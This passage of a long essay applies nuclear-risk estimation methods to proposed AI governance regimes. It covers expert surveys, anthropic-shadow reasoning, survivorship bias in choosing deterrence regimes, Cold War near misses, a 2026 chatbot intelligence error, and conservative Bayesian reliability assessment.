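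A survey avoids the errors that come from multiplying many estimates together, but it doesn't show the experts' reasoning. Scouras objects to asking one expert for the overall risk because nobody is expert in the whole problem. He would divide it into parts and ask specialists about each. The wording of a survey can also change the answers. Barrett and colleagues used an older survey of national security experts by Senator Richard Lugar to estimate the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack, but they suspected that its design had raised the estimates.

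### What reviewers made of the method

Scouras, who edited the volume containing Hellman's chapter, concluded that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was "not (yet) ready for prime time" for measuring the risk that deterrence fails. PRA has succeeded with reactors and spacecraft, but it is much less mature where people adapt to each other's moves and nobody can list their options in advance. He cites an elaborate US government attempt to apply it to bioterrorism, which a National Academy of Sciences report criticised as fundamentally flawed.

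Scouras thinks even a very wide range of estimates would be useful. If careful experts can't say whether the risk is high or low, the common assumption that it is low is unjustified. He also thinks mapping the paths to war is worthwhile even without probabilities, because it shows experts exactly where they disagree.

The National Academies reached a similar view in 2023. They doubted that an overall estimate of the risk of nuclear war would help policymakers much, because it would be so uncertain, but they saw value in using risk analysis for narrower problems and for comparing options. In a follow-up study in 2024, they found few efforts within the US government to assess the overall risk. One exception was at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces and whose analysts update an assessment of each nuclear-armed adversary every day. But the assessment is qualitative,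 and its terms exclude accidental and inadvertent launches, so it does not cover the route that Barrett and colleagues modelled.

### How much risk is acceptable

An estimate matters for policy only if there is a standard to compare it with. Hellman takes his standard from other dangerous technologies. The chance that a modern nuclear power plant fails catastrophically is below 0.0001% a year, so he likened his 2008 range to living among 200 to 5,000 such plants. In the Stanford University handout, he guesses that the vast majority of people would tolerate at most a 0.01% yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war. If such a war killed most people, that level of risk would be about as dangerous for each person as skydiving once a month.

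Even the low end of his 2008 range is twice that limit, so any value in the range supports his verdict that the risk is too high. But the verdict depends on setting aside Bundy's estimate, which would put the risk from the Cuban route alone at 0.002%, below the limit.

Hellman suggests that a risk nobody should accept for a century might be acceptable for a decade. At 0.1% a year, for instance, the total risk over ten years is about 1%. A holding regime that would be intolerable as a permanent arrangement could therefore be tolerable as a temporary step towards an exit.

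Such a standard can show that a regime is too dangerous without showing that any alternative is safer. The National Academies note that Kennedy's blockade of Cuba raised the risk of war, but that leaving the missiles in place might have led to a greater risk later. Hellman makes the related point that a change in nuclear policy could be well worth making if the present risk is 1% a year, even if it would be reckless at a risk of 0.0001%.

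### Using the method for AI

These percentages come from Cuban crises, radar alarms and opinions about nuclear war, so none of them is an estimate of AI risk. People assessing AI risk can still borrow the method of listing the steps to a catastrophe and asking which ones a safeguard would change. In Hellman's chain, keeping American missiles out of Turkey would have affected the first step, and a hotline between leaders affects the later ones.

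The AI proposals also affect different steps toward war. Verified limits on training are meant to make dangerous projects rarer. An incident channel might stop an accident from turning into a confrontation, though it would not prevent the accident itself. A threat of sabotage is meant to discourage bids for dominance, but carrying it out could start a crisis. An estimate that counts only a safeguard's effect on the number of initiating events can therefore be wrong. If a hypothetical safeguard halved that number but doubled the chance that each event became a crisis, the total risk would be unchanged, not halved.

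A new AI regime will have no long record of avoiding catastrophe, but assessors could soon build a record of its partial failures. They could track how many suspicious projects the parties detected, how many of those led to accusations, and how many accusations led to threats. Suppose a regime has been through 20 serious disputes and none has led to a threat of force. If the disputes were similar and independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one leads to such a threat is about 14%. That is still high, but it is more informative about how the regime handles disputes than a count of quiet years would be.

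## Two kinds of survivorship bias

Two problems with drawing lessons from the nuclear age resemble survivorship bias, the error of treating cases selected because they survived as typical of all cases. The first is that seventy-seven years without nuclear war are a fair test of the risk only if we could have observed a failure. Some people argue that we couldn't have, because a nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to observe it. The second problem affects planners who copy a regime because it lasted. They can make this mistake even if they reject the argument about extinction.

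### The argument that survivors underestimate risk

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that it makes historical frequencies understate the risk of such catastrophes. The paper deals mainly with natural disasters. For example, nobody could find a crater from a 100 km asteroid hitting the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here to look for it. On their view, the lack of such a crater does not show that these impacts are extremely rare.

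They illustrated the effect with an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a P = 0.5 chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a Q = 0.1 chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have the eruption, and people would be alive on 50 of those and on all 500 of the others. So only 50 of the 550 planets with people, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past. The general formula for this share is PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

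The true probability of one half is 5.5 times the one in eleven found among survivors. That ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that past frequencies cannot be used to estimate the probability of an event that nobody could survive. They used this conclusion to reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic collisions from cosmic rays.

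Others have applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, describes a popular version: even if humanity destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, we would still find ourselves in the remaining 1%. If that argument worked, we could learn nothing from the long peace about the risk of a war that killed everyone.

### Thomas's reply

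Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that long survival is evidence of a low rate, and that this cancels the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. Their figure of one in eleven is the frequency of past eruptions that survivors should expect if they already know that P is one half. But real survivors can see how many eruptions there have been and want to estimate P.

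Thomas imagines a series of generations on Earth, with a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption before each one. Life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack belongs to a late generation, knows Q, and learns from the geological record how often eruptions have happened. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to that frequency, provided the record is long enough.

An example shows how the argument's three steps fit together. Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. He wants to compare the observed frequency, 1/11, with the much higher rate of 1/2.

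| Evidence | Chance if P = 1/11 | Chance if P = 1/2 | Rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 generations | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by about 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

First, survival is evidence for the lower rate, because life would probably have died out if eruptions were common. Second, as Ćirković and colleagues noticed, even worlds with a high eruption rate tend to have had few eruptions if life survived there, so a low count suggests that the true rate is higher than the observed one. Third, we multiply the two ratios, and the result strongly favours 1/11.

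The answer would be the same for an ordinary coin. If Jacob flips a coin 11 times and gets one head, this favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same 72 to 1. Thomas then adds a dog that has a fixed chance of barking whenever the coin lands heads, and supposes that it never barks. The silence is evidence that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them, so he learns nothing more about the coin from it. In the same way, once Jack has counted the eruptions, learning that none was fatal gives him no further evidence about how often they happen.

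Thomas calls the mistake base-rate neglect. It is like trusting a negative medical test without asking how likely the patient was to have the disease before the test. Someone who looks only at the second row of the table ignores the evidence that survival had already provided.

The reply also applies to events that nobody could survive. If Q is zero, Jack knows before he checks that there were no eruptions. But he can infer this only because he knows that life has lasted this long, which is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. So even if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, the years without one would still be evidence against a high yearly risk.

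### What the dispute assumes about observers

A coin flip doesn't usually change how many people exist, whereas a fatal eruption does. To test whether this matters, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no supervolcanoes. She studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. Thomas argues that Jill should reason about eruptions as she would about coin flips, and that Jack should agree with her because they know the same facts about Earth. They differ only in that each knows which of the two they are, and this has no obvious bearing on eruptions.

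One could object that Jack must take his own existence for granted. The statistician Jonas Moss initially defended this view in comments on Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow*. Crisford answered with a game of Russian roulette. You choose at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and a gun that fires once in 1,000, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to keep it for a second round. But players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about a one in 1,000 chance. Moss conceded that this favoured Crisford's approach, though he was still "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

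Another way is to ask which observers we should think of ourselves as drawn from. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as though you were picked at random from the observers in your universe. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives more weight to universes with more observers. Taylor applied both to a simplified Cold War with one inhabited planet, where the chance of extinction was equally likely to be 99% or 10%. Under both assumptions, survival moved the odds to 90 to 1 in favour of the 10% chance.

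SIA and SSA can disagree when there are several inhabited planets. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, considered planets that last one or two periods. Either every planet has a 50% chance of dying out after the first period or none has any risk, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. With one planet, someone alive in the second period should think there is a 33% chance that planets are risky under either assumption. With two planets, SIA still gives 33%, but SSA gives 37%, and with a very large number of planets SSA gives 40%. With more than one planet, survival is therefore slightly weaker evidence of safety under SSA, but it still lowers the estimated chance that planets are risky from 50%.

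The best answer to Thomas depends on two assumptions that Crisford identified. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some will reach our stage of history however high the risk is. The second is that we should treat ourselves as random members of a group that includes only observers at the same stage of their planet's history as us. If both are true, reaching this stage is no evidence about the risk, so the estimate in Trammell's example stays at 50%. Nothing then cancels the effect that Ćirković and colleagues described, and historical frequencies understate the danger.

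That choice of group is hard to justify. Crisford asks whether "the same stage" means 4.5 billion years into a planet's history or 100,000 years after its inhabitants developed language. He also points out that Bostrom, a co-author of the 2010 paper, has argued elsewhere that this kind of reasoning is respectable only if it does not depend too much on the choice of group. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses a rule that would produce the full effect. Unless someone can defend such a rule, the years without nuclear war should count as ordinary evidence.

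### Nuclear war would probably leave survivors

The shadow would be a smaller problem for nuclear war even if Thomas were wrong. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013), Jeff Kaufman points out that the argument depends on nuclear war killing everyone, when many people would probably have survived. He argues that the size of the bias depends on the ratio of today's population to the population that a war would have left.

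We can estimate the size of the effect by replacing Q with the surviving share of the population in the formula that Ćirković and colleagues used. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war was one half and that a war would have left the world with half its present population. Survivors would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 1.5, compared with 5.5 when Q is 0.1. If the war would have left 80% of the population, the factor would be only about 1.1.

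The bias also depends on what counts as a nuclear war. A single bomb dropped on a battlefield would leave nearly everyone alive to record it, and so would a war that killed 10 million people. In 1950 the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs, so a war then could not have ended humanity. Severe cooling after a much larger war might have killed far more people than the explosions, so the bias matters most for that kind of war.

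Taylor adds a point from Michael Vassar. If nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most people would live after a nuclear war rather than before the first one. We would then expect to find evidence of past nuclear wars, but there is none.

### Choosing a regime because it lasted

Thomas also describes a researcher, David, who looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack in 100 years, but this is weak evidence that the diet is healthy, because David would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence that the diet was healthy.

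A planner who copies Cold War deterrence because it lasted is making David's mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that history contained 20 independent regimes, each with a 3% chance of failing in any given year. Each regime would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 77 years, but there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of them did. A planner looking for a successful regime would probably find one, and might credit its survival to a special method even though it was no safer than the other 19.

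Thomas's reply to the anthropic shadow does not help this planner. He shows that people can learn about a danger from their own survival. They can use the years since 1949 to estimate the risk of nuclear war because the absence of nuclear war in those years wasn't why they chose to study nuclear weapons. But a planner who wants to know how well mutual threats work in general also needs to count the regimes that failed.

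### Listing the cases before looking at the outcomes

The remedy is to decide which regimes to compare, and what counts as failure, before looking at how they ended. People who know some history can't do this perfectly, but they can write down a selection rule that doesn't mention success and then include every case that fits it.

The list below is a small sample of rivalries since 1890 between states or blocs in which each side relied on the threat of a damaging response to discourage an attack.

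| Regime | Years | Nuclear weapons on both sides? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary | 1894–1914 | No | General war |
| Britain and France against Germany | 1934–1939 | No | General war |
| United States and Soviet Union | 1949–1991 | Yes | No open war |
| North Korea against South Korea and the United States | Since 1953 | Only since 2006 | No return to full-scale war |
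| Soviet Union and China | 1964–1989 | Yes | Border fighting in 1969 |
| India and Pakistan | 1966–1971 | No | Full-scale war |
| India and Pakistan | Since 1998 | Yes | Limited war in 1999 |

Four of the seven regimes held if only a full-scale war counts as failure, and three held if the limited war of 1999 also counts. Of the three regimes in which both sides had nuclear weapons throughout, all three held by the looser standard and two by the stricter one. Of the other four, one held by either standard. A planner who considers only the United States and the Soviet Union sees one case and one success.

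The answer can also depend heavily on the date, as the alliances before 1914 show. France and Russia promised to help each other against a German attack, while Germany and Austria-Hungary had a similar pact against Russia, so anyone starting a war risked fighting several great powers. Europe got through crises over Morocco and Bosnia and two Balkan wars without a general war. In the spring of 1914, a planner could have called the alliances a 20-year success. That summer, the same promises helped turn a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a world war.

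Counting years as well as regimes gives more weight to those that lasted longer. The four regimes in which at least one side lacked nuclear weapons for some or all of the time had three full-scale wars in about 103 years, a rate of 2.9% a year. The three nuclear pairs had none in about 95 years. At 2.9% a year, the chance of that would have been about 6%, so the sample gives some support to the view that nuclear weapons made full-scale war less likely. But Korea accounts for 73 of the 103 years and none of the wars. Without it, the rate is 10% a year, and nuclear weapons appear to have made a much larger difference.

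A planner may have a good reason to count only the nuclear pairs, because Waltz thought the bomb made leaders more careful, and the European powers of 1914 didn't have it. He made that argument in 1981, before India and Pakistan openly tested weapons in 1998. Their later behaviour is therefore a better test of it than the Cold War he was trying to explain. They have avoided full-scale war since then, but not all war.

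Selection can also make deterrence look worse than it is, because people remember the regimes that ended in wars and forget those that ended quietly. Argentina and Chile, for instance, built rival fleets in the 1890s and came close to war, then settled their dispute and agreed to limit their navies in 1902. Adding this case raises the success rate of regimes without nuclear weapons on both sides from one in four to two in five.

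The choice of class matters just as much for MAIM. A state that defied a threat of sabotage might lose a data centre or a few months of work, while a state that started a nuclear war could lose its cities. Anyone who judges MAIM by the success rate of the nuclear pairs has to explain why leaders would be as careful when they have less to lose.

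## How to read near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Readers may take the same false alarm as proof that the safeguards work or that they almost failed. To decide which reading is right, we have to find out what prevented the catastrophe.

### What stopped it?

If a control designed for the purpose stopped the event, such as a lock or a rule that two officers must agree, the regime deserves credit, though less if other controls had already failed. If someone stopped it by improvising or disobeying orders, that restraint is dependable only if most people in the job would have done the same, even though nobody designed it. Otherwise, the outcome depended on who was on duty. If luck alone stopped the event, the regime deserves no credit.

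In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. He distrusted the new system and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. No technical check had caught the error before it reached him, so stopping it depended on his judgement.

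The case of the Soviet submarine B-59 is more mixed. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the think tank Chatham House, describes how American forces dropped practice depth charges during the Cuban missile crisis to make the submarine surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He could not reach Moscow, thought war might have begun, and spoke of firing back with a nuclear torpedo. On B-59, three senior officers had to agree to a launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to wait for instructions. So one intended control helped prevent a launch after another had failed. But the other three submarines on the mission needed the agreement of only two officers, so the outcome on B-59 is weak evidence of how safe they were.

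The outcome depended more on circumstances on 27 October 1962, when the American pilot Charles Maultsby strayed into Soviet airspace in a U-2 spy plane because the northern lights had disrupted his navigation. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles until they had to refuel. The United States sent two fighters to escort him home, and because of the Cuban missile crisis they carried nuclear-tipped missiles. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot could physically fire them alone. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided to safety. Khrushchev later told Kennedy that the Soviets could have "easily taken" the plane for a nuclear bomber. Maultsby flew well, but no safeguard ensured that the Soviet fighters would run low on fuel before they caught him.

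### The belief that deterrence fails safe

Engineers call a system fail-safe if it ends up in a harmless state when a part breaks, like a lift whose brakes grip when the cable snaps. Weiner (2023), in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, argues that people usually describe nuclear accidents as though deterrence were fail-safe. In these accounts, calm judgment prevails, technical safeguards work and leaders choose not to launch. The accidents then look like rare exceptions that a country has to tolerate for its security. Weiner thinks that luck played a much larger part in the good outcomes, and that leaders have had less control than they believed.

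One of her examples is a 1961 accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in which an American bomber broke up and dropped two hydrogen bombs that she says "probably should have detonated". On one of them, the fall set off most of the arming steps, and a single low-voltage switch prevented an explosion. The switch was there to prevent accidental explosions, so luck alone did not save North Carolina. But an engineer who learned that only one of the bomb's several safeguards had worked would want to redesign it.

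Weiner also writes that another officer in Petrov's place would probably have started a nuclear war by reporting an attack. This goes further than the evidence, because nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done. They would still have had to believe the report and decide to launch, and they could have waited a few minutes to see whether ground radar confirmed it.

Pelopidas, on whose work Weiner draws, is more concerned with how the fail-safe story affects the people who believe it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* he treats their overconfidence as a danger in itself and asks why they have failed to learn from past crises. One reason is the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into being careful. Pelopidas used unpublished French sources to study how France interpreted the Cuban missile crisis, because some causes of overconfidence are especially pronounced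 in France. He also complains that scholars have often extrapolated from theory when they lacked evidence. The last senior witnesses of the Cuban crisis have died, so fewer people can now correct these scholars from memory.

If leaders do not automatically feel fear, the caution of past leaders is a poor guide to how cautious future leaders will be. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists overconfidence among four biases that affect leaders' decisions. It also notes that many new nuclear powers have personalistic regimes, in which institutions and public opinion do less to restrain the leader.

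### How a good outcome changes people's judgement

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge a decision by its result. They asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision more highly when told that the man had survived than when told that he had died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

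In *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people. The gap between the two versions was 0.77 standard deviations, large for an experiment of this kind and larger than in the original. One likely reason it was larger is that Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions and could try to be consistent, while each person in the later study saw only one. Even people who said that outcomes should not count were influenced by them.

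Near misses can affect people's judgement in the same way as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate a manager who was short of time and skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because it happened to be at the right angle to the sun. In a third, the flaw destroyed the mission. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

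Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to decide whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a severe storm was almost certain. They told participants that the storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About 75% of those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Some of that difference could be reasonable. If the 40% figure was only an estimate, the earlier escapes were evidence that it was too high. Three safe drives are more than three times as likely at a 10% risk as at a 40% risk. But the people in the experiment were told the risk, and the near misses seem mainly to have made it feel smaller. The choices were also imaginary, and a president facing a nuclear alert may think harder than a volunteer answering a questionnaire.

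How people hear about a near miss also affects how they respond to it. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people whose homes had escaped earlier storms became less willing to pay for protection. The effect disappeared when the description drew attention to the damage that had almost happened.

### Were the close calls so close?

Bias can also exaggerate the danger, since a story about almost destroying the world is more exciting than one about a routine alarm. In *"On the brink"—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that few if any came close to nuclear use. He found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were careful and responsible. In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) likewise suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of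 thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

Some of the evidence in the Chatham House report supports them. On B-130, one of the other submarines near Cuba, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready torpedoes, mainly because he feared the political officer on board would report him if he seemed reluctant. The report also lists the British bomber force in October 1962, whose crews sat in their aircraft ready to start their engines. That was dangerous, but nobody in the account tried to launch anything. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that many of their cases are not as well documented as they would like, and welcome other interpretations.

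Both sides agree that careful people prevented disasters. Tertrais counts their care as a strength of the system. Lewis and colleagues stress that these people often broke protocol, and doubt that such judgement can be relied on forever. Still, a run of cautious decisions suggests that caution is common. If ten incidents had each depended on one person, and half the people in such jobs would have launched, the chance of getting through all ten without a launch would have been about one in a thousand. So either officers like Petrov are fairly common, or few incidents depended so heavily on one person.

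That argument rules out only a very high risk. We can't tell from it whether one officer in 100 would have launched or one in 20, and with weapons this destructive the difference matters greatly. Planners also most need to understand Tertrais's "rare exceptions", because one bad exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### What surviving 13 incidents shows

The Chatham House list contains 13 incidents, from October 1962 to the standoff between India and Pakistan that ended in October 2002. If each independently had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear disaster, the chance of surviving all of them was 0.95^13, or about 51%.

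Nobody knows the true chance, so every figure in this table is illustrative. The last column assumes one such incident every five years, because there were 13 in the 65 years between the first Soviet test and the report's publication in 2014.

| Assumed chance of disaster per incident | Chance of surviving all 13 | Yearly risk from such incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.2% |
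| 5% | 51% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 20% | 5.5% | 4% |
| One in three | 0.5% | 6.7% |

Survival is good evidence against the bottom two rows. But it favours a 1% chance over a 5% chance by only 1.7 to one, so someone who shares Tertrais's view and someone who shares Weiner's can both keep most of their original opinion after looking at the 13 incidents. Details about particular cases could change their minds, such as how many safeguards had failed and whether the order to fire was ever likely.

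The incidents were not equally dangerous either. If one had a one in three chance of disaster, the low end of Kennedy's 1962 estimate, and the other twelve had a 1% chance each, the chance of surviving them all was 59%. That is close to the chance of surviving 13 equal risks of 5%, but nearly all the danger would have come from a single event. The incidents were also not all independent, since four of the 13 took place within about two months in 1962. If those four count as one incident, ten remain, and the chance of surviving them at 5% each is 60%.

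The list is probably incomplete as well. Lewis and colleagues say there may be many more incidents, and they found little about China or North Korea. If there were really 52 incidents, four times as many, and each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving them all would be only 7%, so a lower risk per incident would become more plausible. More near misses mean that dangerous incidents happen more often, but if none led to war, they also suggest that each incident is less likely to do so. So news of another Cold War false alarm is not automatically a reason to raise an estimate of the yearly risk.

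### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a near miss in which the error came from an AI system (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to the article, a report circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

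*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary intelligence work. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

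The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead says a Special Operations Command analyst found the error. It may have confused whoever found the error with the analyst who had used the chatbot, since The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also says that officials found it. Neither version explains whether the rules required anyone to check the chatbot's output. If they did, an intended control worked, though only at the last stage. If an official just happened to be suspicious, the military was relying on improvisation. CNN found that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. This makes improvisation more likely but doesn't prove it.

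Tertrais's doubts about Cold War stories apply here too. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of CNN's four anonymous sources. If the Americans had boarded the ship, they would presumably have found no nuclear components, and China might have responded with a furious protest. A war would have required several more steps. Still, the early checks clearly failed, because a false claim passed from a chatbot to an armed operation without anyone stopping it.

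The episode also shows that people can catch an AI system's mistake if they go back to the original evidence, but they may become less likely to do so. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender". It found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Petrov, by contrast, doubted his machine because it was new and he knew its weaknesses. A regime that depends on people like him may become less safe as trust in its machines grows, even if they make fewer mistakes.

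### Why AI regimes need near-miss reporting from the start

The public learned about the Chinese ship because four people spoke to reporters months later. Three senators then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the incident, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Leaks are a poor way for a regime to learn about its weaknesses, because they depend on someone being worried enough to speak out.

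Governments classified many nuclear close calls to protect military secrets and perhaps to avoid embarrassment, and researchers needed decades to piece some of them together. Lewis and colleagues contrast this with airlines, which analyse accidents in depth and share what they find. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

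A near-miss report should record which controls ought to have stopped the event, which of them failed, what finally stopped it and what could have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI regime has 100 serious errors in a year. The first check catches 90, a second catches eight, and the remaining two do no harm only through luck. There are no catastrophes to count, but the reports show that the two checks together miss one error in 50. Planners could fix that before an error causes harm.

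If reporting began only after a scare, nobody could tell whether a rise in reports meant more errors or more honesty. Agreement would also be harder to reach. Lewis and colleagues observe that the United States and Britain attract more scrutiny than other nuclear states because they release more information. AI developers and governments would also attract more scrutiny by reporting honestly, so they are more likely to accept a common duty to report before any of them knows whose incidents will be the most embarrassing.

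Rivals will not want to tell each other exactly how their systems fail, since an enemy could exploit the details. But they could keep full reports at home for independent investigators to read, and use an incident channel to share only the type of error and the kind of control that stopped it.

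## How much credit can pass from the nuclear record to an AI regime

Governments have to decide whether to adopt an AI regime before near-miss reports can show how it is working. At that point the nuclear record may look like the best evidence they have. Safety engineers face a similar problem when they approve a new control system for an aircraft or a reactor, and they have worked out in some detail how far an old system's record can count as evidence that a new one is safe.

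### Why failure-free operation is not enough

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

Nobody can confirm a failure rate this low by running the system and waiting. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

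Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely but is quick to test. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. A regime between rival states also acts rarely, but nobody can test it by putting real leaders through thousands of real crises. Officials could send thousands of practice messages through an incident channel, which would show whether messages arrive but not whether a frightened president would believe them.

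Littlewood and Strigini give the example of engineers who want a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. The engineers have to be more or less convinced that the system is that reliable before they start testing. As with nuclear deterrence, most of the confidence has to come from evidence other than the track record.

### What else counts as evidence

Engineers can test the parts of a system separately and calculate how the whole should behave. In failure mode and effect analysis, they list the ways each part might fail and trace the consequences. This method is good at finding weak links, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. Building prototypes, keeping designs simple and making only small changes to a trusted design also add some confidence.

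Each of these has a weakness. Engineers usually derive their model of how the parts fit together from the design, so it tends to leave out whatever the designers overlooked. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real system. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to a part that wasn't meant to bear it.

Independent review probably helps less than people expect. In experiments where separate teams wrote the same program, the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second version added less protection than it would have if the failures had been independent. Reviewers of an AI agreement who all trained in nuclear strategy might likewise miss the same problems.

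Still, before relying on an AI regime, planners could collect much of this evidence for it. Inspectors could hold an exercise to test whether they can find a hidden training run, and outsiders could look for ways to cheat. The results would be about the AI regime itself, so nobody would have to argue that they carry over from nuclear weapons.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after some 20 years and thought their basic message still held, though they denied having set one numerical limit for all systems. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to check whether the simulation was accurate. They also complained that nobody was recording how well recommended practices worked, such as how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

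The engineering argument closest to the nuclear analogy is that a new product will be reliable because similar products were. Littlewood and Strigini identified two problems with it in 1993. First, there may be too few past products. By Laplace's rule, even ten successes in ten attempts leave a one in 12 chance that the next attempt fails, and nuclear deterrence counts as one success at most. Second, the new product may not be similar enough to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini couldn't say how far experience with automatic landing systems applied to computerised flight controls, and those two systems are much more alike than nuclear deterrence and an AI regime.

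### The worst case that stated beliefs allow

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from beliefs that are too vague to form a complete prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* because engineers can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, uses the evidence to update every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the most pessimistic result.

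Suppose an assessor in 1949 will say only that there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1% or less. In the worst case, war is otherwise certain, so the chance of war in the first year is just over 50%. After 77 years without nuclear war, a yearly risk near 100% is no longer a serious possibility. The worst alternative is now a yearly risk of about 1.7%, which is high enough to be dangerous but low enough that there was a fair chance of avoiding war for that long. The worst-case chance of war in the next year is then 0.46%.

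Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe the current state of the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They replaced separate solutions with a general one, which covers assessors who give probabilities for several ranges of failure rate and systems that have already failed a few times. They emphasise that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst case depends on the question. An assessor therefore can't use one pessimistic set of assumptions for every question. By their formula, the assessor in the example should expect at least an 83% chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 50 years, and the rate behind this worst case is about 1.4% instead of 1.7%.

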